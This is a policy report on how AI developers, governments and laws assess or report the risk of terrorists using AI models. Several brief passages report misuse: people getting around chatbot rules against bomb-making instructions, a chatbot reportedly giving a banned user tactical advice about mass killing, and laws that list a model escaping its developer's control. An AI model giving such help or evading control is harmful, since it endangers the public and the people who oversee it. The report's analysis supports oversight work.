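Terrorism is a motive, and an AI company usually cannot see its users' motives. A filter that blocks help with a dangerous virus works equally well against a jihadist, a hostile government's scientist and a student with no cause. On this view, adding terrorism to the list would count the same danger twice. It would also force companies to decide whose violence is terrorism, including in countries where governments use the word for their opponents. In the case of the Yemeni weapons cell, a company would have to decide whether the Houthis are terrorists or a government, which it doesn't need to do to refuse everyone help with a ballistic missile.

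Developers can also defend their high severity thresholds. OpenAI says it set its threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The earlier comparison of bombings with an engineered epidemic supports this approach, provided the epidemic is likely enough. A safety team that spent half its time on car bombs might miss the most serious failure.

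Many terrorist attacks fall below that threshold, but the deaths add up. If AI helped terrorists kill 500 more people a year, the total would reach 2,000 in four years without any single attack meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI does not say in the definition whether it would count separate attacks together. Brobst also argues that developers have a commercial reason to take such attacks seriously, because one major AI-assisted attack could bring the heavy regulation they want to avoid.

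Plots that combine several kinds of help are a harder problem for harm-based categories. Suppose a cell uses one model to translate a weapons manual, write appeals for a fake charity, search stolen emails for a guard's shifts and plan an escape route. A conventional weapons team, a fraud team and a cyber team might each see one minor request, and no team might see the request about the escape route. In the earlier example of a four-stage attack, small improvements at every stage added up to a large one, but testers who examined each stage separately would find no crossed threshold.

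Categories also influence where developers put their safeguards. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, models refused requests about explosives far more often than requests about avoiding detection, which doesn't fall under any weapon category. Explosives are missing from the frameworks too, so developers can evidently protect against a danger without listing it. But they have to think of the danger first, and a good way to do that is to imagine how a terrorist would carry out an attack.

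Both sides are partly right, because a category in a framework can serve two purposes. The first is to set a capability threshold, which works badly for terrorism. No single ability makes a model useful to terrorists, so a threshold would either be vague or repeat the existing ones. The second is to make somebody responsible for assessing one kind of attacker across all the categories. This requires no new threshold or public list of terrorist groups, only a recurring assessment of which attackers use the model, what they ask for and whether the combined help makes them more dangerous.

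The known cases support assessing terrorism as a risk in its own right. Boko Haram's reported work on drones and raids, the Finnish teenager's plan for a stabbing and the Delhi suspect's alleged questions about a rocket all fall outside the dangers that OpenAI tracks and the thresholds that Anthropic has set. But public cases are a biased sample, because an attempt to make a virus might stay secret. The companies have better evidence in their own records of banned accounts. The present categories are adequate if nearly all the terrorist requests in those records concern biology, chemistry or hacking, but if most concern guns, bombs, drones and logistics, developers are leaving most of the terrorism they already see outside their main risk assessments.

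## Do governments keep terrorism assessments that cover AI?

The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United Nations all publish regular reports on terrorism, and officials in each have warned about terrorists' use of AI. None appears to publish a recurring estimate of how likely an AI-assisted attack is and how much harm it would do. A bill that the US House of Representatives passed in November 2025 would create a yearly assessment of terrorists' use of AI, but it would not require such an estimate.

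### American threat assessments

The most obvious place for such an estimate is the Homeland Threat Assessment, which DHS has prepared since 2020. The latest public edition, published in October 2024, covers 2025. It briefly forecast that terrorists would use AI for operations, messaging and recruitment. MeriTalk reports that it also warned that people had got around the rules meant to stop chatbots from giving out bomb-making instructions. In the passage MeriTalk quotes, DHS then discussed what this meant for personal data in healthcare and finance, not for bombings.

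DHS had published no new edition of its threat report by March 2026, according to The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026), and none appears to have followed. But Klippenstein's *Leaked Doc* describes a draft of the 2026 edition, marked "For Official Use Only", which became public in January. The draft ranks domestic violent extremists as the most active plotters and puts the threat from people in the United States inspired by foreign groups at its highest in five years. Klippenstein's article does not mention AI, but it describes only parts of the draft, which may still cover the subject.

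Before the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, a DHS spokesperson said that terrorists were experimenting with AI to "explore ways to use explosives and biological agents", according to ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026). This is more specific than a forecast about "operations", but the spokesperson didn't say how many cases DHS had seen, so the statement doesn't show how common such experiments are.

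US law requires the intelligence agencies to publish a broader assessment every year. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, deals mainly with the coming year. It covers terrorism, AI and weapons of mass destruction under headings in three different chapters. A terrorist who used AI to work on a chemical weapon would belong under all three. As with the AI developers' frameworks, nobody has to consider the three together unless that is an official's job.

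The assessment names terrorists and their aims. According to Fox News, it rates lone attackers as the most likely terrorist threat inside the United States and describes the Islamic State and al-Qaeda as less able than before to organise complex attacks. Its coverage of AI varies from year to year. At the hearing on the 2024 edition, the CIA director said that hostile groups in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Defense One (2026) found no meaningful discussion of AI and disinformation in the 2026 report or at its hearing. A change in officials' priorities seems at least as likely to explain this as terrorists losing interest in such videos.

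Two papers by JCAT, the joint American counterterrorism team, deal directly with terrorists and AI. The first, from May 2024, covers propaganda, planning, training and cyberattacks, and the second, from June 2026, covers fraud. JCAT issues such papers only as occasional aids, so neither has a set schedule for updates. The 2024 paper gives no estimate of likelihood. It covers only foreign extremists and people in the United States linked to or inspired by them, which excludes, for example, a neo-Nazi with no foreign connection. The paper is more useful for preparedness than for assessing risk, because it advises police to review their policies regularly, preserve digital evidence properly, and report suspicions to fusion centres, the offices where state and local agencies share intelligence.

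### The 2024 report on AI and CBRN weapons

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required DHS to report on how the technology might affect CBRN threats. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it that June, according to MeriTalk.

The DHS report's central finding was that AI might influence "the means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack", as quoted in Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). This finding raises a concern but does not estimate the size of the effect. The passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) refers to the attackers only as "malign actors".

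One of the report's more specific concerns was "cloud labs", laboratories that customers operate remotely. An attacker without a laboratory could use one to produce parts of a weapon, possibly under a false identity. Most novices in the Boston trial failed at physical laboratory work, with or without AI. A cloud lab would remove much of that obstacle by doing the work for them, so the trial's result is less reassuring if attackers can rent one.

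FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the remedies DHS proposed. Officials would decide which data about dangerous organisms and chemicals to keep out of the public databases that AI developers train on. They would also write standard test questions for AI models and define which answers are too dangerous. Outside experts would test models before release, and testers who passed background checks could receive training on the threats.

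None of this was binding. But DHS also told Nextgov that it would include AI in its established threat and risk assessments. This was the most important promise for assessing terrorism risk, because it would have made the work recurring instead of limited to a single report.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The report remained public, but the order no longer directed agencies to follow it up. Congress then broke up the office that had written the report, through the DHS spending law for 2026. Coyle (2026) reports in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that the office's training staff moved to FEMA and that a coordinator now oversees the dispersed work in place of an assistant secretary. He thinks some of the transfers make sense but expects the work to lose influence. There is no public sign that DHS kept its promise about the standing assessments, though it may have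 done so in classified work.

Other parts of the government also lost specialists. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) cites former officials who said the White House had up to 30 people working on biological security at the end of Biden's term and at times nobody dedicated to it under Trump. They also said reorganisations had split up units responsible for biological threats at DHS and ODNI. The revised policy on screening DNA orders was due in August 2025 but had not appeared a year later. A White House official replied that the Biden policy had been inadequate and that the administration was strengthening it. Signs of renewed interest by August 2026 included briefings on biological risk between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies.

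The losses extended to counterterrorism more generally. A July 2026 report counts more than 1,300 people removed from DHS bodies that prevent or respond to terrorism, according to an announcement by the Office of Senator Gary Peters, *Peters Report Finds Trump Administration Has Dismantled Critical Counterterrorism Infrastructure*. Peters is the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee and has a political interest in the report's conclusion. The number of departures is easier to check than his claim that they made attacks more likely.

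### Seventeen assessments without a level of risk

Biden's order also required federal agencies to assess how AI could endanger critical infrastructure, such as water, food and energy supplies. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments by January 2024. GAO, the congressional watchdog, checked them against six activities it considers the foundation of a sound assessment and published the results in December 2024.

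All 17 of the agencies' assessments identified how each sector used AI, and 15 fully explained their method. But GAO found that only one identified how likely any of the risks were, and none measured both likelihood and harm. As a result, seven assessments only partly matched countermeasures to risks and ten did not match them at all, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says*.

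The agencies had some excuse, since the order gave them 90 days and DHS's guidance did not fully cover what GAO was looking for. DHS gave them three categories of risk, one of which was "attacks using AI". That category included physical attacks as well as hacking, whoever carried them out, so a terrorist plot would fit, but no agency had to consider terrorists in particular.

The order required new assessments every year. The second round was due at the end of January 2025, days after Trump revoked the order. DHS had agreed to correct its guidance, as GAO recommended, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026. DHS said a wider review of infrastructure policy had put the work on hold, and estimated that it would finish by 31 March 2027, more than two years after GAO asked it to act quickly.

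### The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act

On 19 November 2025, the House passed H.R. 1736, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would make the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the assessments. The Director of National Intelligence would only have to be available for consultation, although some accounts put the Director in charge.

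| Provision | What the House text requires |
|---|---|
| Who | The Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the Director of National Intelligence |
| Subject | Threats to the United States from the use of generative AI for terrorism |
| Required contents | Incidents from the previous calendar year, and recommended countermeasures |
| Frequency | Within one year of the bill becoming law, then every year for five years |
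| Publication | The unclassified part on a DHS website, with a classified annex allowed |
| Congress | A briefing for the responsible committees within 30 days of each assessment |

Read literally, the timetable requires six assessments, one in the first year and five afterward. If the bill became law in December 2026, the last would be due in December 2032.

The bill would require DHS to analyse a narrower range of incidents than its title suggests. They cover only two purposes: spreading extremist messages to radicalise and recruit people, and developing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Daniel Goldman, a Democrat who supported the bill in the House, told members that it also covered the use of AI to "plot attacks", but the text does not list plotting, explosives, drones, hacking or fraud. DHS could add these because the list is a minimum, but it could also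 comply with the law while ignoring most of the plots described earlier, and it would not have to include the Delhi suspect's alleged questions about a rocket.

The bill also might not cover an American who acted alone and had no foreign connection. It would require DHS to analyse the use of AI by "a foreign terrorist organization or individual", and "foreign" may or may not apply to "individual". However, the House changed the bill's long title from threats posed by "terrorist organizations" to threats posed by the use of AI "for terrorism", which suggests that its members wanted to include people outside organisations.

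Despite its name, the bill requires a "threat assessment", and DHS would not have to estimate likelihood or harm. This omission matters most for rare attacks. If nobody tried to make a biological weapon with AI in a given year, DHS would have no incident to analyse, whether the yearly chance of success was one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. DHS would only make recommendations, so no spending or other action would depend on its findings.

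Still, the assessments could improve on today's counts of plots, which depend on what police and courts disclose. The bill would require the FBI and the intelligence agencies to share what they know with DHS, which would also have to review information from fusion centres. Six yearly reports using the same definition would show a trend more reliably than cases reported in newspapers. The bill places no duties on AI companies, so the assessments would include their records only if the companies shared them or investigators obtained them.

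Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a Senate version, S. 4762, on 11 June 2026. The Senate sent the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026) to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and in early September the government's publishing office still listed the bill as introduced. Scott's earlier draft of the bill has the same duties, timetable and publication rule as the House text.

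Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless one becomes law first. The Senate could pass the House bill unchanged and send it to the president, or pass its own and send it to the House. If neither bill becomes law, their sponsors would have to introduce new ones in the next Congress, even though nobody spoke against H.R. 1736 in the House debate.

### The United Kingdom

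Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, follows the formula for risk more closely than any of these American documents. For each danger, including several kinds of terrorist attack, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and impact. For deliberate attacks, they place the likelihood over two years in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%.

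The register, however, has treated AI separately from terrorism. The 2023 edition listed AI among "chronic" risks, which build up slowly, and in 2025 the government moved these risks to a separate publication. Officials may have considered AI when they scored terrorist attacks, but readers cannot tell how much it affected the scores. The likelihood bands are also wide enough to hide a large change. If AI doubled the chance of an attack from 0.3% to 0.6%, the attack would stay in the 0.2% to 1% band.

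Ken McCallum, director general of the UK's domestic intelligence service, MI5, said in October 2025 that terrorists had tried to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets. MI5 can see suspects' messages and devices, so his statement is better evidence of such attempts than most outsiders have. He did not say how many attempts there had been or whether AI had helped. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, based at MI5, also judges how likely an attack is and sets a national threat level from "low" to "critical". This is a single rating for all terrorism, so it does not show what AI contributes.

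Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has to report every year on how those laws are working. His July 2025 report has a chapter on generative AI, in which he recommends that the government consider making it a crime to create or possess a computer program designed to stir up hatred. Hall can see secret material and does not work for the agencies he reviews, so he is well placed to find gaps in the law. But his job is to judge whether the law is adequate, which he can do without estimating how many attacks AI will cause.

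### The European Union and the United Nations

Europol, the EU's police agency, has published a report on terrorism every year since 2007. The 2025 edition recorded 58 attacks in 2024, of which 34 were completed, five failed and 19 were foiled by the authorities. It discussed generative AI mainly as a tool for propaganda.

Europol's count of terrorist attacks includes plots that failed. It does not estimate the likelihood of future attacks, but if member states also recorded whether each plotter had used AI, and for what, Europol could begin to compare success rates with and without AI. However, national governments decide which attacks count as terrorism before they report them, so some differences between countries' figures reflect their laws.

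The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and the UN's crime research institute published a guide called Algorithms and Terrorism in 2021. It describes possible uses of AI in cyberattacks, physical attacks, fundraising and propaganda, but found no clear evidence that terrorist organisations were yet using AI directly. The guide is now mainly useful as a list of possibilities, since former Boko Haram members say their factions had AI units within a few years of its publication.

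A separate UN team monitors the Islamic State and al-Qaeda for the Security Council and reports about every six months. Its reports are more up to date than the guide, and recent ones have mentioned AI, mostly in connection with propaganda. But its mandate does not cover far-right attackers or lone actors with no link to those networks. The team also relies heavily on information from governments, which may exaggerate a group's abilities in order to win foreign help or understate them to avoid embarrassment.

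| Question | United States | United Kingdom | EU (Europol) | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a written assessment? | Yes, but the public has seen no Homeland Threat Assessment since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it name terrorists and their intent? | Yes | Kinds of attack in the register, terrorists in MI5's statements | Yes | Yes, for the Islamic State and al-Qaeda |
| Does it cover AI? | Briefly, or in occasional papers | Yes, but apart from terrorism | Briefly, mostly propaganda | One guide, then brief mentions |
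| Does it estimate likelihood and harm? | Not for AI-assisted terrorism | For terrorism, without showing AI's effect | No, it counts past attacks | No |
| Is it repeated? | ODNI's is yearly; the papers on AI are not | Yes, at irregular intervals | Yearly | Every six months, except the guide |
| Does a decision depend on it? | None that is public | Emergency planning | None directly | Sanctions, but not because of AI |

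Governments therefore have the opposite weakness from AI developers: they know a good deal about attackers but publish little about what AI gives them.

### What government testers look for

Two government bodies could help close that gap because they test AI models themselves, sometimes before release. Developers give them early access under voluntary agreements.

CAISI, the American testing institute, took its present name in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattack, biological threats and chemical weapons. AISI, the British institute, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. The British government gave it a similar focus at the same time and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counterterrorism. The announcement's examples of crime were fraud and child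 sexual abuse. Neither government named terrorism as a separate subject for testing, though AISI's criminal misuse team could easily take it on.

Their existing tests are still relevant to terrorism. For example, the results of AISI's simulated network attacks apply whatever the attacker's motive. The omission matters more for conventional attacks, because neither body appears to publish regular tests of whether models help people plan a shooting, arm a drone or build a homemade bomb. GAO's covert test in 2026 covered such attacks, but only because a senator requested it.

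Political attention has followed the same pattern. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in spring 2026, Trump administration officials came to favour government oversight of unreleased models after new models proved able to hack into computer networks. No comparable demonstration has yet drawn attention to conventional terrorism.

### What outsiders cannot check

Governments may have better assessments than the ones they publish. ODNI offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting", and Britain keeps its full risk assessment secret. Classified assessments could contain chat histories from seized phones, intercepted messages about which AI models a group prefers, warnings from AI companies, and numerical estimates of likelihood. Officials have good reasons to withhold these, since a group that learned police were reading certain accounts would stop using them.

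The House bill is weak evidence that no good classified assessment exists. Its opening section describes the challenges from terrorists' use of AI as "not well understood". Some of the members who passed it sit on committees that receive classified briefings, and they might not have wanted a new assessment if a good one already existed. But legislators also write bills to get information published or to show voters that they are acting. The departures of specialists are a stronger reason for doubt, because classified assessments also need people to write and update them.

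Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The National Research Council discovered mathematical errors in DHS's bioterrorism assessment only because the department had asked outside scientists to review it. A government could similarly have people with security clearances review its AI assessment, then publish their view of the method without revealing any intelligence. It could also disclose the assessment's date and the official responsible, as a company with a confidential assessment could.

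Even if H.R. 1736 became law, DHS would still have considerable freedom over what the public saw. The bill bars anything marked "For Official Use Only" from the published part, and the leaked 2026 Homeland Threat Assessment has that marking.

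## Which laws oblige AI developers to assess or report terrorism risk?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to assess certain severe risks and report certain incidents. None lists terrorism as a separate risk. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and some cyberattacks, whoever is responsible, but mostly leave out the guns and bombs that terrorists use most. H.R. 1736, the bill in Congress, would bind only a government department. Britain has the law that comes closest to requiring companies to assess terrorism risk, but Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines.

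### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

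The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means.

According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Explosives are not among them, although Heath's summary of the Code includes them. Developers must judge the likelihood and severity of each risk, which companies mostly fail to do for terrorism in their own frameworks.

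The Code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, the Code's wider list includes risks to public safety, public security and critical sectors. Terrorism fits that description, but the Act limits systemic risks to those that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and can spread at scale. A developer could argue that advice on car bombs fails this test because weaker models give it too. That argument would be harder to defend if the developer's model had helped plotters in several countries. Terrorism can therefore count as a systemic risk under the Code, but the Code does not clearly require developers to assess it.

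### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

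Those large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of "catastrophic risk".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
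| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident puts lives in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company with these duties, so developers may worry more about the publicity than the money. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The law does not require the framework to cover terrorism, so an auditor would have no reason to object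 to one that leaves it out.

All three laws define a catastrophic risk in almost the same words. A model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
2. without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
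3. escape the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis. The laws also exclude risks from information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, which could rule out much of what chatbots tell terrorists. GAO, for example, acknowledged that the information its investigators got from chatbots was not new.

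### Three invented attacks

The hypothetical cases below show what these laws require. In each, a terrorist uses a large developer's model after January 2028, when all the duties apply, and attacks somewhere the law covers. The three states' laws share columns because the answers are the same under each. The answers are interpretations of the laws' texts, since no court appears to have ruled on these points.

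| Invented case | EU: assess beforehand? | EU: report afterwards? | States: assess beforehand? | States: report afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle bomb kills 20 people after a chatbot helped the bomber | Not clearly | Probably | No | No |
| Someone tries to make a toxin with a chatbot's help and fails | Yes | No, unless somebody is seriously hurt | Yes, if the model could help cause mass casualties | No |
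| Gunmen use a chatbot to plan an attack on the electricity grid that costs over $1 billion | Perhaps, as a threat to a critical sector | Probably | No | No |
| An AI agent hacks the grid without supervision, at the same cost | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, if enough of the cost is property damage |

The bombing's 20 deaths are too few to pass the state laws' casualty threshold, but serious injuries also count, so it would pass if it also seriously injured 31 people. It would still not be a catastrophic risk under these laws, because explosives are not on the list of weapons and the chatbot only gave advice. The same would be true of a bomb that killed 500 people. Lowering the threshold would not bring ordinary bombings under these laws, so legislators would have to change the list of model conduct that the definition covers.

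The EU's reporting duty has a much lower threshold, so a developer might have to report a bombing even if it never had to assess the risk of one. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a single death (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadline as ten days, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report. The developer could still argue that its chatbot made no difference, as in the dispute over what AI added to the Delhi bombing. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, not this one.

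In the toxin case, all four laws require developers to assess the danger, but none requires a report because nobody was hurt. California's legislators chose this outcome for some kinds of incident. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments limited those incidents to cases that actually cause harm. In the EU, developers include near-miss data in their incident reports only if the near misses seem connected to a serious incident that happened.

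Under present laws, officials might receive no report of an attempt until one succeeds. This gap weakens risk assessment because failed attempts are the best evidence of how many people are willing to try, which is the least certain input in Righetti's estimate of deaths from a homemade virus.

The grid attack may not meet the state laws' $1 billion threshold even if losses exceed that amount, because the laws count only damage to or loss of property. If the attackers destroy $200 million of equipment and the blackout costs businesses another $900 million in lost production, perhaps only the $200 million counts.

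The condition about human oversight also makes the state laws less likely to apply the more closely terrorists supervise the model. An attack on the grid meets the definition if a terrorist leaves an AI agent to carry it out alone, but may not if the terrorist approves each step. The EU's Code avoids this problem because its list includes cyber offence whether or not a person is in charge.

In the EU, the developer has two days to report the attack if it causes "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If engineers restored power within hours, as they did in Ukraine in 2015, the developer could argue that the disruption was reversible. It would probably still have to report the destroyed equipment within 15 days as serious harm to property.

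In all of these cases, developers can report only what they find out. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, its developer would probably not know how it had been used unless the police or a journalist revealed it.

### Duties to remove terrorist content

Older legal duties that mention terrorism by name concern published content. Under an EU regulation that has applied since June 2022, online services must remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. The regulation covers services that store users' material and make it available to the public, so it does not apply to private chatbot conversations. It might apply to conversations that users share through public links, and Islamic State supporters have shared such links on Telegram.

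The UK's Online Safety Act requires risk assessments as well as the removal of content, the only duty Heath mentions. Services that let users share content must assess in writing how likely users are to encounter terrorist material, separately from other illegal content, and how likely the service is to be used to commit or assist terrorist offences. The regulator, Ofcom, has been able to enforce the resulting safety duties since March 2025, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

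Ofcom has said that the Act covers AI products that let users share generated content or chatbots with one another, and those that search many websites. As passed in 2023, the Act does not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user and does not search the web. A companion app like the one that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail could therefore fall outside it. In February 2026, the British government promised to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots. Even then, the duties would address propaganda better than attack planning, unless the government also applied the part about assisting offences to private conversations.

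### The White House accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord does not specify which dangers companies should look for, so a company could keep all its commitments without assessing terrorism risk, and nobody could sue it for breaking them.

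Congress had not passed a national version of the state laws by July 2026 and appears not to have done so since. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 that month, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to enact one, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

Congress could also override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. All three states provide for companies to meet their incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules, though Illinois would accept those rules only if they also required independent audits. If Congress pre-empted the state laws with a weak federal one, companies would have fewer duties than they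 do now, but a strong federal law could extend those duties to the whole country.

### Export controls on two models

Heath writes that the US temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. He mentions this only in passing and doesn't give the reason, which remains unclear. But he contrasts the episode with controls meant to keep technology from terrorists, which he says no government is publicly known to have placed on an AI model. This suggests he does not think terrorism was the reason.

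Export controls would be a poor substitute for the duties described above. They can stop a company from supplying a model abroad, but they do not require it to find out how terrorists use the model, and they would not affect an attacker already in the country.

### Should there be a duty specific to terrorism?

The main reason to create a new legal duty is that the existing ones don't cover most known terrorist uses of AI. A new duty would also keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage to competitors that spend nothing on terrorism risk.

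Opponents can object to such a duty for the same reasons as to a terrorism category in the companies' own frameworks, mainly that it would overlap with existing work. They can also object to the cost, but that would matter less to developers with revenue above $500 million, which already have to assess catastrophic risks, than to a small company. A duty that covered every chatbot would be much harder to justify.

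Disclosure is a more serious problem, because companies have good reasons to keep such assessments secret. The states have partly dealt with this by letting companies redact what they publish and by exempting incident reports from public-records laws. California's legislators justified the exemption by finding that disclosure "could threaten public safety". However, a company might still write a vague assessment for fear that victims' lawyers would obtain a frank one. Legislators could reduce that incentive by limiting the use of these assessments in lawsuits, though this would put victims at some disadvantage.

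A milder option is official guidance with no penalty for ignoring it. GIFCT and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, have recommended that governments work with experts on regulatory guidance for AI providers about violent non-state actors. This would help companies that want to act but would do little to make other companies act.

A narrow reporting duty seems easier to defend than a new category of risk. Large developers could send officials a confidential yearly summary of serious attempts to use their models for terrorism, including failed attempts and those involving conventional weapons. Developers would not have to predict anyone's motives, and officials would get figures that no public source provides. New York may not need a new law for this, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements that support safety and transparency.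 However, a developer could argue in court that conventional attacks fall outside the Act's purpose.

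## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, killed her mother and a sibling at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", but had not told the police. Her motive remained unclear in the days after the attack, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, so the shooting may not have been terrorism. But a company that suspects a user of planning a terrorist attack must also decide whether to tell the police, and may know as little about the user's motive.

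### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a police referral. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI also said it tries not to over-report because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's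 ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly. If so, the rule was the problem, because people who plan an attack for months may show the clearest warning signs long before they act.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Mother Jones, an American magazine, later reported that ChatGPT had given her tactical advice about mass killing, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). The magazine did not disclose its sources.

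Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, police already knew about her mental health problems and had removed guns from the home, but the guns were later back there. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded police to look at the guns again, or they might have filed it with earlier concerns that had not led them to do enough. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called the decision "a missed opportunity". This seems fair, because even a modest chance of preventing eight deaths would have justified a visit.

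### What changed afterwards

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. Its reviewers can now refer a user to the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and she said they would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if they found it today. She wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the new rule may have existed before the shooting. It could have helped only if OpenAI had applied it to accounts it had already banned. The Logic reported that Solomon later asked OpenAI to recheck conversations it had flagged over the previous year, and that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told him this had begun.

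OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Since July, it has told parents when it bans a teenager's linked account for violent threats or similar violations, according to 24.hu's *Kulcsfontosságú funkciókkal bővült a ChatGPT szülői felügyelet módja* (2026).

In June 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would make chatbot companies disclose their thresholds for reporting users who intend to harm someone. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026) mentions no duty to report these users. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*, the bill would apply to chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship and would set penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, with larger fines for offences. The bill was still before Parliament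 in late September, and setting up the new regulator would take about 18 months.

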